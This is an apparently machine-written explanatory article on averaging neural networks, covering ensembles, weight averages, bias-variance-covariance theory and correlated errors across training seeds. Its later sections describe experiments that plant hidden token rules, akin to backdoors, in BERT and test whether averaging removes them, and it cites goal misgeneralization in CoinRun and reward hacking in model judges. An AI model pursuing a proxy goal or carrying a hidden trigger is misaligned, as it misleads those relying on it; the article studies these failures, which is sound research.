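# Correlated errors and hidden rare failures in averaged models

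## What it means to average models, and why people do it

Model averaging combines several trained neural networks into one system. The idea is old in statistics. Models from separate training runs make partly different mistakes, so combining them can cancel some of those mistakes. Since 2022, a version that takes less compute has spread from image classifiers to language models. Engineers train several copies of one network, average the copies' internal numbers, and keep the single network that results. They mostly do this to raise benchmark scores. Some also hope that the average will behave better than any single copy on inputs unlike the training data, which matters more for safety.

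### Checkpoints, fine-tuning and seeds

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights or parameters. Training changes the weights in small steps to lower the loss, a measure of how badly the network's outputs fit the training examples. Developers train large models in stages. In pretraining, they start from random weights and train on a huge, general dataset, which for a language model means trillions of words or word fragments ("tokens"). They save copies of the weights, called checkpoints, along the way. In fine-tuning, they continue training the pretrained checkpoint on a smaller set of examples chosen for a particular task or style of answering. Many language-model developers now add a stage between the two, called mid-training, which continues pretraining on better data.

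Training involves chance, and a seed is the number that starts the random-number generator. Two runs that differ only in their fine-tuning seed start from the same pretrained weights and use the same examples, learning rate (the size of the steps) and number of steps. They differ in the order in which the examples arrive and in the starting values of any weights that fine-tuning adds to the network. When researchers turn BERT, a Google language model from 2018, into a classifier, they add a final classification layer. The 2,100 runs behind *Fine-Tuning Pretrained Language Models* (2020) vary the seeds for that layer and for the data order. LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that uses fewer computing resources, freezes the pretrained weights and trains small added matrices. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) explains that the seed in LoRA sets the starting values of one kind of added matrix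 and the shuffling of the data. Many programs also use the seed for dropout, which randomly switches off units during training.

Sometimes training runs differ only in the order of their data. The Allen Institute for AI (AI2) released three mid-training runs of its OLMo 2 1B model, with the seeds 42, 666 and 42069. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026) uses one as a control and another as a reference trained on the same data in a different order.

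What a seed controls depends on the code, and researchers can get this wrong. *Late-Layer Fusion is Enough* (2026) found that its seed had controlled the initial weights and dropout but not the shuffling, so training used the same batches in the same order for all three seeds. The paper therefore calls its reported spread a lower bound.

Runs of this kind usually end up close together but not identical. In *Altair-Nidhogg* (2026), a study of merging methods for a model that makes classification decisions, two models trained with the same recipe but different seeds disagree on 9.5% of test decisions. Changing the pretraining seed has a much broader effect. *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization* (2026) notes that this seed fixes all the network's starting weights and the order of the entire pretraining corpus. It therefore determines the checkpoint that every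 downstream run starts from. The models in a typical average share that checkpoint.

### Unfamiliar inputs and the proxy

An in-distribution test uses new examples from the same source as the training data. An out-of-distribution test uses examples that differ systematically from the training data, such as pencil sketches for a network that trained on photographs. A model can do well on one and badly on the other, because more than one rule may fit the training data.

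Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent on CoinRun, a simple video game in which the player starts at the left of a level and must get past enemies and obstacles to a coin. They used reinforcement learning, in which the agent received a reward (10 for the coin, 0 for everything else) and adjusted its weights to earn more reward. In every training level the coin lay at the far right, next to a wall, and the agent became good at reaching it. When the researchers moved the coin to random places, the agent still dodged the enemies and ran to the right-hand end, but it generally ignored the coin.

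"Go right" is a proxy, meaning a rule that fits the training data as well as the intended rule ("get the coin") but differs from it elsewhere. Other papers call this a shortcut, a heuristic or a spurious feature. The training reward did not distinguish between the two rules, and "go right" was apparently easier to learn. The coin may still have had some influence, since the agent missed it less often than an agent that ignored coins would have. Placing the coin at random in just 2% of training levels made the agent go for it far more often. The failure was also consistent across training seeds, so averaging models trained with different seeds would probably not remove it.

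Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) point out in *Goal Misgeneralization* that two settings of a model's weights can both score well in training but behave differently at test time. Which one a training run reaches depends partly on inductive bias, the tendency of an architecture and training method to favor some rules over others, and partly on chance, such as the random starting weights. The balance between the two matters a good deal for averaging, because inductive bias pushes every run the same way and chance makes the runs differ.

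### Three things that people call averaging

A network with weights θ gives the output f(x; θ) on an input x. The k fine-tuned models, or members, have weights θ₁ to θₖ.

- An **ensemble** runs every member and averages the predictions: [f(x; θ₁) + … + f(x; θₖ)] / k.
- A **weight average** runs one network whose weights are the average of the members' weights: f(x; [θ₁ + … + θₖ] / k). Merging, fusion and "model soup" are other names for it.
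- A **mean over seeds** averages the members' scores: [score(θ₁) + … + score(θₖ)] / k.

Ensembles and weight averages are deployable systems. Running an ensemble of k models takes k times as much compute as running one model, while running a weight average takes the same compute as one model. The two generally give different outputs, because a network's output is not a linear function of its weights. A mean over seeds, by contrast, is only a statistic about k separate models, none of which need have the mean accuracy. For example, *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds* (2025) reports the mean and variance of accuracy over five fine-tuning runs on each of a set of language tasks.

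*Project Greenhouse* (2026), an effort to build an open search system, reports both an average of models and an average of scores. Its engineers fine-tuned a ranking model four times, with small differences in seed and hardware, and then averaged the four sets of weights. The averaged model, which can itself rank documents, scored 0.547 over one group of test collections on a standard 0-to-1 measure of ranking quality. This was 0.003 above the mean of the four models' separate scores, a gain the engineers considered close to the noise between runs.

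### The model soups experiments

Engineers who fine-tune a large model usually try many settings, keep the run that scores best on held-out data, and discard the rest. In *Model soups*, Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) asked whether the discarded runs could be useful. They took CLIP ViT-B/32, an OpenAI network pretrained on images and their captions, and fine-tuned it 72 times on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. For each run, they randomly chose the learning rate, weight decay, training length, label smoothing and data augmentation.

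The uniform soup averages all 72 sets of weights. The greedy soup adds models one at a time, from highest to lowest held-out accuracy, and keeps each one only if the accuracy of the average does not fall. It kept five of the 72. The test sets were ImageNet and five sets of images from shifted distributions, including sketches.

| 72 fine-tuned CLIP models | ImageNet accuracy (%) | Average over five shifted sets (%) |
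|---|---|---|
| Best single model | 80.38 | 47.83 |
| Second-best single model | 79.89 | 43.87 |
| Greedy soup | 81.03 | 50.75 |
| Uniform soup | 79.97 | 51.45 |
| Greedy ensemble | 81.90 | 49.44 |
| Ensemble of all models | 81.19 | 50.77 |

On ImageNet, the greedy soup beats the best single model by a modest 0.65 points. On the shifted images it wins by 2.9 points, and the uniform soup, which is slightly worse than the best single model on ImageNet, wins by 3.6. As the second row shows, the two best single models are half a point apart on ImageNet but four points apart on the shifted images, so the usual way of choosing a model gives rather little information about how it will perform under a shift.

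The method also improved results for ViT-G, a much larger Google network. The greedy procedure kept 14 of 58 models, and their average reached 90.94% accuracy on ImageNet, a record at the time, and 85.02% on the shifted sets. The single model with the best held-out accuracy scored 90.72% and 84.38%. The gains on text classification were smaller, from zero to 0.8 points.

These are real gains on unfamiliar inputs, and they are the best early reason to take the hope seriously. But the members differed in their training settings as well as their seeds, and the researchers found that averaging two models helps more when they have moved away from the checkpoint in more different directions. The shifted sets also did not isolate a particular wrong rule, the way the moved coin does.

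Averaging the weights of two good networks usually produces a bad one, unless both lie in the same basin, a region of weight space where the loss does not rise along a straight line between models. Fine-tuned models that start from one checkpoint often share a basin, though a high learning rate can carry a run out of it. Separately pretrained models do not share one. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) averaged language models from independent pretraining runs, and the result performed close to random guessing. In continued pretraining from a shared start, its weight-averaged models, called soups, slightly outperformed ensembles. Weight averaging therefore needs a shared checkpoint and cannot draw on the diversity that different pretraining seeds would supply. An ensemble of k models can use that diversity, but it takes k times the compute to run.

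Within a basin a soup can come close to an ensemble. For two members Wortsman and colleagues derived an approximation to the gap between their losses:

soup loss − ensemble loss ≈ ½ α(1 − α) × [ −C + β²V ]

Here α is the weight on the second member (½ for an even average), and β is a scaling factor that calibrates the soup's confidence. C is the curvature of the soup's loss along the line between the members. If the loss dips between them, C is positive and favors the soup. V measures how much the members' outputs differ across the answers that are plausible under the soup. It always favors the ensemble, but it shrinks when the members are similar or the soup is confident. The formula tracked the measured gap well once the researchers left out the highest learning rate. However, with 20 models that differed only in seed, the ensemble improved calibration (the agreement between a model's confidence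 and its accuracy) and the soup did not.

### Weight averaging in 2025 and 2026

Language-model developers average models mainly during mid-training. According to *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), AI2 averaged three runs with different data orders to make its 7-billion-parameter model, and four runs for each of its 13- and 32-billion-parameter models. Across six data mixes, a model averaged from three runs always equalled or beat the best of the three. For *Olmo 3* (2025), AI2 merged two runs of the 32-billion-parameter model with different seeds. The two runs scored 66.8 and 65.4 on a group of mathematics tests, and the merged model scored 69.7. Early trials at 7 billion parameters showed no similar gain, and AI2 used a single run at that size. *Limite 1B* (2026) averaged three runs of a much smaller model that differed in shuffling seed and learning rate, and the averaged model also beat each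 run on a mathematics benchmark.

Other developers average successive checkpoints of one run, which smooths out noise in that run without a second seed. For *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), NVIDIA found that averaging improved scores by 2 to 4 points across 12 benchmarks while the learning rate stayed constant. The gain had mostly disappeared by the end of training, after the learning rate had fallen, but NVIDIA still chose an averaged checkpoint as its final base model.

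Huang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Trajectory Soup*, combined the two practices at Ant Group. They ran several branches from one checkpoint, averaged the best checkpoints within each branch, and then averaged across branches. Their best three-branch soup scored 68.96 on a broad set of benchmarks, against 68.55 for the best average within a single branch. That soup used the full training of all three branches. With total training held equal, the score was 68.72.

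Averaging runs that differ only in their seed has helped less consistently. *Altair-Nidhogg* found that such averages neither hurt nor measurably help performance. In *Temporal Self-Distillation* (2026), a study of video models, the best merge of five seeds scored 36.08, below the best single run at 36.48, while a merge of two runs with different training tasks scored 37.12.

Developers also want to combine specialists, such as one model for code and another for search. They can average the specialists or use distillation, which trains a student model to match the outputs of its teachers. *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) combines twelve specialists into one model by distillation. *Strong Starts, Simple Recipes* (2026) uses a weight average of the specialists only as the student's starting point.

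### Two doubts

Most of the recent gains are on benchmarks of mathematics, code and knowledge, where a wrong rule like the one in CoinRun might not show up. There are two reasons to doubt that averaging helps against such rules.

The members start from one checkpoint and usually train on the same examples, so they may all learn the same faulty proxy. If every agent runs to the right, their average probably will too. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that, in their own method, merging more branches does not remove the error they share.

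A mean may also hide a rare bad run. Suppose a developer fine-tunes a model twenty times with different random seeds, and on an unfamiliar test nineteen runs score 90 and one scores 30. The mean is 87, which would probably not cause concern, even though none of the models scored 87. A developer who trained once and shipped the result would have had a one-in-twenty chance of shipping the model that scored 30.

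## Theory: which errors averaging removes and which it leaves

Averaging can remove only the errors that differ from run to run. An exact formula expresses this and shows how soon extra members stop helping. Wood, Mu and colleagues (2023), in *A Unified Theory of Diversity in Ensemble Learning*, credit the formula to Naonori Ueda and Ryohei Nakano, who in 1996 extended the bias-variance decomposition of a model's error to ensembles.

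### Bias, variance and covariance

Take one input whose correct answer is a number, y. A training run produces a model that outputs f on this input. The seed is random, so f is random too. Write μ for the mean of f over all the runs that the training procedure could have produced, and E for an average over those runs. The expected squared error of a single run is

E[(f − y)²] = (μ − y)² + E[(f − μ)²]

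The difference μ − y is the bias, the error that would remain after averaging infinitely many independent runs. The other part is the variance, σ², which measures how widely single runs scatter around μ. Expanding the square also gives a cross term, but it vanishes because the deviations f − μ average to zero.

Now let an ensemble average the outputs of M members that come from the same procedure. Its mean output is still μ, so its bias is the same as a single member's. To get its variance, square the average deviation, which gives M² products, and divide them all by M². In M of these products a member's deviation multiplies itself, and the expected value is σ². In the other M(M − 1), the deviations of two different members multiply each other, and the expected value is their covariance, c. Writing f̄ for the ensemble's output, this adds up to

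E[(f̄ − y)²] = bias² + σ²/M + ((M − 1)/M) × c

The bias term does not contain M, so adding members does not change it. The variance term is inversely proportional to the number of members, and this reduction is the benefit people usually expect from averaging. The covariance term grows from zero for a single model towards c for a large ensemble. It is positive when something the members share, such as a checkpoint or training set, pushes them all away from μ in the same direction. If c equals σ², the members are identical and the ensemble is no better than any one of them.

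A related identity, from Anders Krogh and Jesper Vedelsby in 1994, does not involve probabilities. On any input, the ensemble's squared error equals the members' mean squared error minus their mean squared distance from the ensemble's output. Suppose the correct answer is 5 and two members output 5 and 9. Their squared errors are 0 and 16, with a mean of 8. The ensemble outputs 7, each member is 2 away from that, and the ensemble's squared error is 8 − 4 = 4. An ensemble therefore never has a larger squared error than its members have on average, though it can easily do worse than its best member, as it does here. If both members had output 9, their distance from the ensemble's output would have been 0 and the ensemble's squared error would have been 16.

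The formula assumes that all members come from the same procedure, which is true when only the seed differs. *DICE* (2021), a paper on training diverse ensembles, gives the version for members from different procedures. The bias term is then the square of the members' mean bias, so a model that overshoots by 2 and another that undershoots by 2 average to zero bias. Lin, Tan and colleagues (2023) argue in *Spurious Feature Diversification Improves Out-of-distribution Generalization* that biases can cancel in this way when members rely on different proxies. Changing only the seed cannot make them cancel, because every run of one procedure has the same μ.

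### How far extra members help

Suppose that every pair of members has the same correlation ρ, so that c = ρσ². The variance of the average is then

σ² × [ρ + (1 − ρ)/M]

When M members each have variance σ² and pairwise correlation ρ, their average has variance ρσ² + (1 − ρ)σ²/M. Adding members shrinks only the second term, so the variance stays above ρσ², the variance floor. With σ² = 1 and ρ = 0.6, the average of ten members has a variance of 0.6 + 0.4/10 = 0.64, compared with 0.1 if the members were independent.

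Another way to express this is as an effective number of members, the number of independent members that would give the same variance:

effective number = M / (1 + (M − 1)ρ)

In the example this is 10/6.4, so ten members are worth about 1.6 independent ones. However many members are added, they cannot be worth more than 1/ρ, or about 1.7. The correction comes from survey statistics, where Leslie Kish set it out in 1965. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) applies it to panels of language models that grade other models' answers, and *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (Fortuna and Bertalanič, 2026) applies it to teams of language models that answer the same question.

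| Members | Variance at ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.3 | ρ = 0.6 | ρ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| 5 | 0.20 | 0.44 | 0.68 | 0.92 |
| 10 | 0.10 | 0.37 | 0.64 | 0.91 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.31 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| Highest possible effective number | no limit | 3.3 | 1.7 | 1.1 |

Whatever ρ is, averaging two members removes half of the variance that averaging can remove, and averaging ten removes 90% of it. The squared bias adds to the variance that remains. If the bias in the example were 1, a single member would have an expected squared error of 2, and an ensemble of ten would have 1.64.

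According to the formula, averaging reduces error much more when failures are rare and independent. Suppose that one run in twenty outputs a number that is too high by 10, and that all other runs are exactly right. The expected squared error of a single run is 5, made up of a squared bias of 0.25 and a variance of 4.75. An ensemble of twenty has an expected squared error of 0.25 + 4.75/20, or about 0.49, a tenth as much. A weight average may also reduce the error from a rare bad run, but only if that run lies in the same basin as the others. A mean over seeds does not reduce it.

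### Voting

Classifiers give labels and not numbers, so engineers often combine them by majority vote. Take five members that choose between two answers, each of them wrong on 20% of inputs. If their errors are independent, the majority is wrong whenever three or more members err, which has the probability

10 × 0.2³ × 0.8² + 5 × 0.2⁴ × 0.8 + 0.2⁵ ≈ 0.058

Now suppose that all five members fail together on 10% of inputs, perhaps because they use the same proxy and it gives the wrong answer there. On the other 90% they err independently. To keep its overall error rate at 20%, each member must err on one in nine of those inputs. The majority is then wrong on about 1.15% of them. The vote is now wrong on 11.0% of all inputs (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.0115 ≈ 0.110) instead of 5.8%, though each member is as accurate as before. Going from five members to eleven would cut the error rate to 1.2% if all errors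 were independent, but with the shared failures it would stay just above 10%.

The correlation between two members' errors is 0.44 in this second case, but correlation alone does not determine how well a vote will do. Suppose instead that 36% of inputs are hard, and that each member errs independently on five in nine of the hard inputs and never errs on the rest. Each member is still wrong 20% of the time, and the correlation is still 0.44. But the majority is wrong on 21.7% of inputs, slightly more than a single member, and this rises towards 36% as members are added. This happens because voting amplifies the most common answer, which is wrong on the hard inputs.

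Fortuna and Bertalanič give a limit on how much voting can change accuracy. If members are independent once the input is fixed, each has accuracy p, and there are two possible answers, then the accuracy of a very large vote differs from p by at most 2p(1 − p)(1 − ρ). This limit is 17.8 points for both of the correlated examples. A very large vote would gain 10 points in one and lose 16 in the other.

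These cases also show the limits of the squared-error formula. Wood and colleagues found an exact counterpart for cross-entropy, the loss that most classifiers and language models train on. It splits the ensemble's expected loss into the members' mean bias, plus their mean variance, minus a measure of their disagreement. It holds only if the ensemble averages the members' logits, the raw scores that a network turns into probabilities, rather than the probabilities themselves. They also proved that no such split exists for right-or-wrong scoring, because the gain from combining members always depends on the correct labels as well as on how much the members disagree. The theory is therefore safer to apply to a loss than to accuracy.

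### From ensembles to averaged weights

So far the averaging has been of outputs. Ramé, Kirchmeyer and colleagues (2022), in *Diverse Weight Averaging for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, extended the formula to averages of weights. Their starting point is that a network's output is nearly linear in its weights over short distances. Let θ̄ be the average of the members' weights, and let δₘ be the difference between member m's weights and θ̄. For a small δₘ,

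f(x; θ̄ + δₘ) ≈ f(x; θ̄) + (gradient at θ̄) · δₘ

Average this over all members. The left side becomes the ensemble's output. On the right, the gradient terms cancel, because the differences δₘ add up to zero by the definition of an average. What remains is f(x; θ̄), the output of the weight average. The two methods therefore agree to first order, and the leftover error is of the order of Δ², where Δ is the largest distance between any member's weights and θ̄. The formula for a weight average is the ensemble's formula with this extra part:

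expected squared error = bias² + σ²/M + ((M − 1)/M) × c + (a locality term of order Δ²)

Since c cannot exceed σ², a weight average's expected error should be no higher than a single member's, apart from the locality term. That term only bounds the mismatch between the weight average and an ensemble, which may go in either direction, so it is not always a penalty. The formula by Wortsman and colleagues for the gap between a soup and an ensemble estimates this mismatch.

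Members that differ more in behavior have a lower covariance term, but their weights also tend to lie further apart, which raises the locality term. Ramé and colleagues tested this on OfficeHome, a collection of images in four styles. They fine-tuned networks on three styles, tested them on the fourth, art, and combined 20 runs at a time.

| How the 20 runs differed | Weight average, accuracy (%) | Ensemble, accuracy (%) |
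|---|---|---|
| Same starting weights, similar training settings | 67.3 | 66.1 |
| Different starting weights in the final layer | 65.0 | 67.5 |
| Same starting weights, very different training settings | 56.6 | 64.3 |

The middle row matters for runs that differ only in their seed, because the seed often sets the final layer too. Varying that layer improved the ensemble by 1.4 points and made the weight average worse by 2.3, so a weight average may not match an ensemble even when the members share a checkpoint. The mismatch is much more severe in the bottom row, where poor training settings also made the ensemble worse.

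Lin and colleagues analyzed effects beyond first order in a simplified two-layer network, where one layer selects features and the other turns them into an answer. In an ensemble of two such networks, a feature that both use counts twice as much as a feature that only one uses. In their weight average, it counts four times as much, because the overlap doubles the feature's weight in each layer. This helps if the shared feature belongs to the intended rule, but if it is a proxy, the weight average relies on it more than the ensemble does.

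### Correlation shift and diversity shift

The formula alone does not show which of its terms grows on unfamiliar inputs. Ramé and colleagues linked this to two kinds of shift that Ye, Li and colleagues had defined a year earlier in *OoD-Bench* (2021).

Ye and colleagues divide the features of an input into those that determine the label and those that do not. The shape of an airplane makes it an airplane, while its color is irrelevant. Let z stand for a value of the irrelevant features, p for probabilities in the training data, and q for probabilities in the test data. Some values of z occur in only one of the two datasets, and these produce **diversity shift**:

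½ ∫ |p(z) − q(z)| dz, over values of z found in only one dataset

Other values occur in both, but go with different labels in each. These produce **correlation shift**:

½ ∫ √(p(z) q(z)) × Σ |p(y|z) − q(y|z)| dz, over values of z found in both

The sum runs over the possible labels y, and the square root gives little weight to values that are rare in either dataset. Both measures range from 0 to 1.

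OfficeHome is an example of diversity shift because its test images are in a style that the network did not train on. The standard example of correlation shift is ColoredMNIST, a set of handwritten digits colored red or green. The color usually goes with the label in the training data, but that relation is reversed in the test data. *Rethinking GA2Ms* (2026) relates diversity shift to the older concept of covariate shift, in which the mix of inputs changes but the relation between input and label does not. Ramé and colleagues treat diversity shift and covariate shift as the same thing, and they define both diversity shift and correlation shift over whole inputs instead of over features.

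Their proposition on bias assumes that, on inputs like the training data, the mean of all possible runs is almost exactly right. This is reasonable for a large network with plenty of representative data and enough training. Under this assumption, the squared bias on the test data has two parts. The first comes from correlation shift, where an input has one correct answer in training and another at test time. Every well-trained run gives the old answer, so the mean does too, and its error is the size of the change. Averaging does not reduce this error, and weight averaging did not help when they tried it on ColoredMNIST. The second part comes from support mismatch, and is the mean's error on inputs that could not have occurred in training. The training data do not constrain the model on these inputs, so the proposition does not determine how large this part is.

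The proposition on variance needs much stronger assumptions. It places the network in the kernel regime, an idealization of very wide networks in which training barely moves any single weight and the network behaves like a linear model around its starting point. A function K(x, x′), the kernel, then measures how strongly training on input x′ changes the output on input x. The kernel depends only on the architecture and the starting weights. If the training inputs also have equal norm (K(x, x) has the same value λ for all of them) and hardly influence one another, the variance on a new input x is roughly

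K(x, x) − (1/λ) × Σ K(x, xₛ)², summed over the training inputs xₛ

Each training input reduces the initial variance at x, and inputs more similar to x reduce it more. The variance is therefore small near the training data and large far from it. Averaged over a test set, it rises with a standard measure of the distance between the training and test inputs, which is how the proposition links variance to diversity shift.

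Together, the two propositions suggest that averaging helps with diversity shift but not with correlation shift. Consistent with this, averaging diverse runs set a record on DomainBed, a group of image benchmarks where diversity shift dominates according to Ye and colleagues' measure. But the propositions support this division less strongly than they appear to.

Both results use squared error, and the proposition on variance describes an idealized network. It assumes that training inputs hardly influence one another, which is closer to the truth at the start of training than at the end, when similar examples do interact. Ramé and colleagues only sketch an argument for that later case. The formula also applies less clearly to fine-tuning runs that differ only in their seed, which share starting weights and training data while everything else varies. In a strict kernel regime, runs that start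 from the same weights and fit the same data exactly should end up as nearly the same function, whatever the order of the data. It therefore seems safer to read the formula as a guide to where the training data leave a model free to vary than as a prediction of how much runs with different seeds will vary.

Unfamiliar inputs raise bias as well as variance, because they bring in support mismatch, and this is how a proxy causes errors. In CoinRun, any level with the coin away from the right-hand wall was a new input. The right behavior in the old levels had not changed, so this is not correlation shift by the definitions of Ramé and colleagues, yet the agents failed in the same way across seeds. By the feature-based definition of Ye and colleagues, it is closer to correlation shift, because the right-hand end of the level no longer predicts where the coin is. Averaging helps on new inputs when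 the runs scatter around the right answer, but not when they give the same wrong answer, and neither proposition shows which will happen.

### Why a shared checkpoint's quirk acts as bias

The formula needs one more step to show what sharing a checkpoint does. Imagine pretraining many checkpoints with different pretraining seeds, and fine-tuning each of them many times with different fine-tuning seeds. The law of total variance splits the variance over all these runs into two parts:

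σ² = τ² + ω²

The between-checkpoint part, τ², is the variance of the checkpoints' means, where a checkpoint's mean is the average output of all the fine-tuning runs that could start from it. The within-checkpoint part, ω², is the variance among runs of the same checkpoint, averaged over checkpoints. If an ensemble combines M runs of one checkpoint, its variance is

τ² + ω²/M

Averaging runs from one checkpoint shrinks only the within-checkpoint part of the variance, ω². The between-checkpoint part, τ², remains as the variance floor, and ρ is now its share of the total, τ²/(τ² + ω²). In the earlier example, ρ = 0.6 would mean τ² = 0.6 and ω² = 0.4. The average of ten runs from one checkpoint would then have a variance of 0.64, compared with 0.16 for two runs from each of five checkpoints and 0.1 for one run from each of ten. But someone would have to pretrain the extra checkpoints, and only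 an ensemble could combine them.

For a developer with only one checkpoint, the between-checkpoint part is more naturally described as bias. Once the checkpoint is fixed, runs with independent seeds have zero covariance, and as M grows their average approaches that checkpoint's own mean rather than μ, the mean over all checkpoints. Suppose pretraining happened to give one checkpoint an unusually strong tendency to judge an animal by the background of the picture, and fine-tuning does not remove it. This tendency varies by chance across possible checkpoints, so there it counts as variance, but it is the same in every fine-tuning run of this checkpoint, so averaging those runs cannot remove it. Ramé and colleagues make a similar point about pretraining, which in their analysis affects both the bias, through the features the network starts with, and the variance, through the kernel.

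The developer cannot find such a quirk by watching how much the runs disagree. Afrin and Shihab write each judge's error as a part that all judges share plus a part of its own. The shared part remains in the average at full size but adds nothing to the disagreement between judges. The paper proves that the shared part cannot be detected from the scores alone: if all the judges rate an answer two points too high, their scores are the same as if the answer really were two points better. Fine-tuning one checkpoint twenty times therefore gives an estimate of ω² but not of τ² or the bias, and agreement among the runs on an unfamiliar input does not rule out a shared mistake.

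Fortuna and Bertalanič measured a close analogue, using repeated answers from a single language model instead of repeated fine-tuning runs. They asked open models with 3 to 20 billion parameters for rough numerical estimates and averaged up to 30 answers from the same model. Error shared by a model's answers made up about 87% of the squared error, and averaging 30 answers cut the mean error only from 1.84 to 1.71 orders of magnitude. The true proportion may be lower, because some reference answers were implausible and a wrong reference answer can't be distinguished from an error that all the answers share. The 87% is also not an estimate of ρ for an averaged model, because separate fine-tuning runs differ in their weights, while repeated answers come from the same weights.

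The theory does not supply that estimate either. The formulas hold whether ρ is zero or nearly one, and nothing in them forces members to learn the same proxy. A checkpoint might hold the features for both the intended rule and the proxy, and the fine-tuning seed might determine which one a run learns. Most of the variance would then be between runs from the same checkpoint, and averaging would remove much of it. ρ could also vary across inputs. Runs could err independently on ordinary inputs and still all fail on the few where a shared proxy gives the wrong answer. Measuring τ² requires several pretrained checkpoints with several fine-tuning runs from each, and measuring the bias requires unfamiliar inputs with known correct answers.

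## Experiments with planted proxies: what survives averaging

The formulas do not specify how much the models being averaged have in common, so some researchers control this themselves. They plant a proxy in the training data, choose which models can learn it, and look for it in the averaged model. In these experiments, a proxy survives averaging almost intact if every model learned it, but it fades and sometimes disappears if only one did.

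### Token rules in movie reviews

Zaman, Choshen and Srivastava (2023), in *Fuse to Forget*, planted rules in SST-2, a set of short movie reviews labelled positive or negative. They invented new tokens, here called A, B and C, and set aside part of the training data, about a fifth the size of the rest. In each review in this part, they inserted tokens at random places and let a simple rule set the label, whatever the sentiment of the review. They used seven rules, including these four:

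- **Single token:** A makes the review negative and B makes it positive.
- **Ordered pair:** the review is negative if A comes before B, and positive if B comes before A.
- **Token in context:** A or B sets the label, as in the single-token rule, but C is also present.
- **OR:** the review contains two tokens and is negative only if both are A.

A quarter of the remaining reviews also received a random token but kept their true labels, so a token alone did not mark a review as altered.

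The researchers fine-tuned BERT on this mixture for one to three epochs (passes through the data), until its accuracy on held-out reviews with the planted rule exceeded 0.95. Each model then judged ordinary reviews by sentiment and altered reviews by the rule. To combine two models, they moved in a straight line from one set of weights to the other,

θ = (1 − α)θ₁ + αθ₂

and measured accuracy on both kinds of review along the way.

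In one pair, one model had learned the ordered-pair rule and the other the token-in-context rule. Around the middle of the line between them, both rules were gone, while accuracy on ordinary reviews held up and sometimes exceeded that of both models. In another pair, both models had learned the token-in-context rule, but only one had learned the ordered-pair rule and only the other had learned the OR rule. Their average kept the shared rule with a small drop in accuracy and mostly lost the other two. This is the most informative comparison in the paper because all three rules were of the same artificial kind, and the main difference was whether one model or both had learned them.

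The researchers then averaged six models, each with its own rule. The averaged model followed almost none of the rules, scoring around chance on the altered reviews. It did better on ordinary reviews than the individual models (p < 0.05). A single BERT model trained on all six datasets together still followed all but a few of the rules.

A model with the single-token rule also labels every token-in-context review correctly, because A or B sets the label in both cases. The two models therefore both scored perfectly on the token-in-context test, but accuracy on that test fell partway along the line between their weights. The models apparently computed the same answers differently, and the averaged weights did neither computation well. An ensemble would have kept the behavior, since both members give the same label. So a weight average can lose an error or a correct behavior that all its members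 share, if they compute it differently.

These rules may also be easier to remove than a natural proxy. In CoinRun, "go right" competed with the intended rule, and an agent that learned it had little else to guide its actions. The BERT models needed their planted rule only for the altered reviews and had also learned to judge sentiment, so losing the rule did not hurt their performance on ordinary reviews.

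### How quickly unshared knowledge fades

Another experiment by Zaman and colleagues shows how the fading depends on the number of members. They fine-tuned four copies of GPT-2, an OpenAI language model from 2019, each on 1,000 news articles shared by all four and 2,000 of its own. They measured memorization by comparing how well a model predicted the articles with how well the original GPT-2 did. A score of 1 means the model predicted them no better than the original, and a lower score means more memorization.

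| Models averaged | Score on the members' own training sets | Score on the articles all members saw |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| 2 | 0.48 | 0.23 |
| 3 | 0.66 | 0.24 |
| 4 | 0.76 | 0.24 |

Memory of the shared articles hardly changed, while memory of the rest faded steadily but did not vanish. A fine-tuned copy scored about 1.5 on another copy's training set, because heavy fine-tuning had made it worse at predicting unfamiliar text. Compared with that, 0.76 still shows considerable memorization.

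Simple arithmetic explains much of this. Let θ₀ be the checkpoint and τₘ the change that fine-tuning made to the weights of member m. The weight average is

θ₀ + (τ₁ + … + τₖ)/k

Averaging k models keeps a change at full size if every member made it, but shrinks it to 1/k if only one did. The rule that depends on the change may fade gradually, or collapse once the change becomes too small.

Zaman and colleagues offer a related explanation, that different models store shared knowledge in similar weights and unshared knowledge in different ones. They tested it with Fisher information, which measures how sensitive a model's answers are to each weight. For one weight θ and N examples, their version is

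F = (1/N) × Σ (∂ log p(y|x) / ∂θ)²

where p(y|x) is the probability that the model gives label y to review x. They computed F on 200 ordinary reviews to find the weights behind sentiment. To find the weights behind a planted rule, they reversed the labels of the same reviews and inserted tokens that matched the reversed labels, so that only the rule gave the right answer. They then scaled each model's values to add up to 1 and compared models. If a and b are the scaled values for two models, their measure of overlap reduces to Σ √(aᵢbᵢ), which is 1 when the models rely on the same weights to the same degree and 0 when they rely on entirely different weights.

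The models with the token-in-context and ordered-pair rules had an overlap of 0.81 for sentiment and 0.69 for their different rules. For the token-in-context and single-token models, the figures were 0.77 and 0.68. Overlap was lower for the rules than for sentiment, as expected, but the differences are modest and come from only two pairs of models. With an overlap of 0.68, the rules were also far from occupying separate weights. Fisher information shows which weights matter but not which way fine-tuning moved them, and two rules can cancel in the same weights if fine-tuning moved those weights in different directions.

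### Biased samples of tweets

The researchers also tried a less artificial proxy, using PAN16, a set of tweets with information about their authors' age and gender. They drew two biased training samples. In one, men wrote 80% of the tweets with a positive label and 20% of those with a negative label, while age was balanced. In the other, the same percentages applied to young authors, and gender was balanced. A BERT model fine-tuned on either sample learned to associate the label with the group.

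They measured bias by how much the rates of predicted labels differed between the groups. Averaging the two models reduced this gap from 0.185 to 0.063 for age and from 0.122 to 0.047 for gender. It also reduced the difference in true positive rates by 68% for age and 47% for gender. Accuracy fell by about half a point in both cases.

These figures slightly overstate the method's benefit. The researchers chose a different mix of the two models for each bias, with a weight of 0.3 on the age-biased model when they measured age and 0.4 when they measured gender, so no single averaged model achieved all the reductions. They acknowledge that the average also picks up some of each member's bias.
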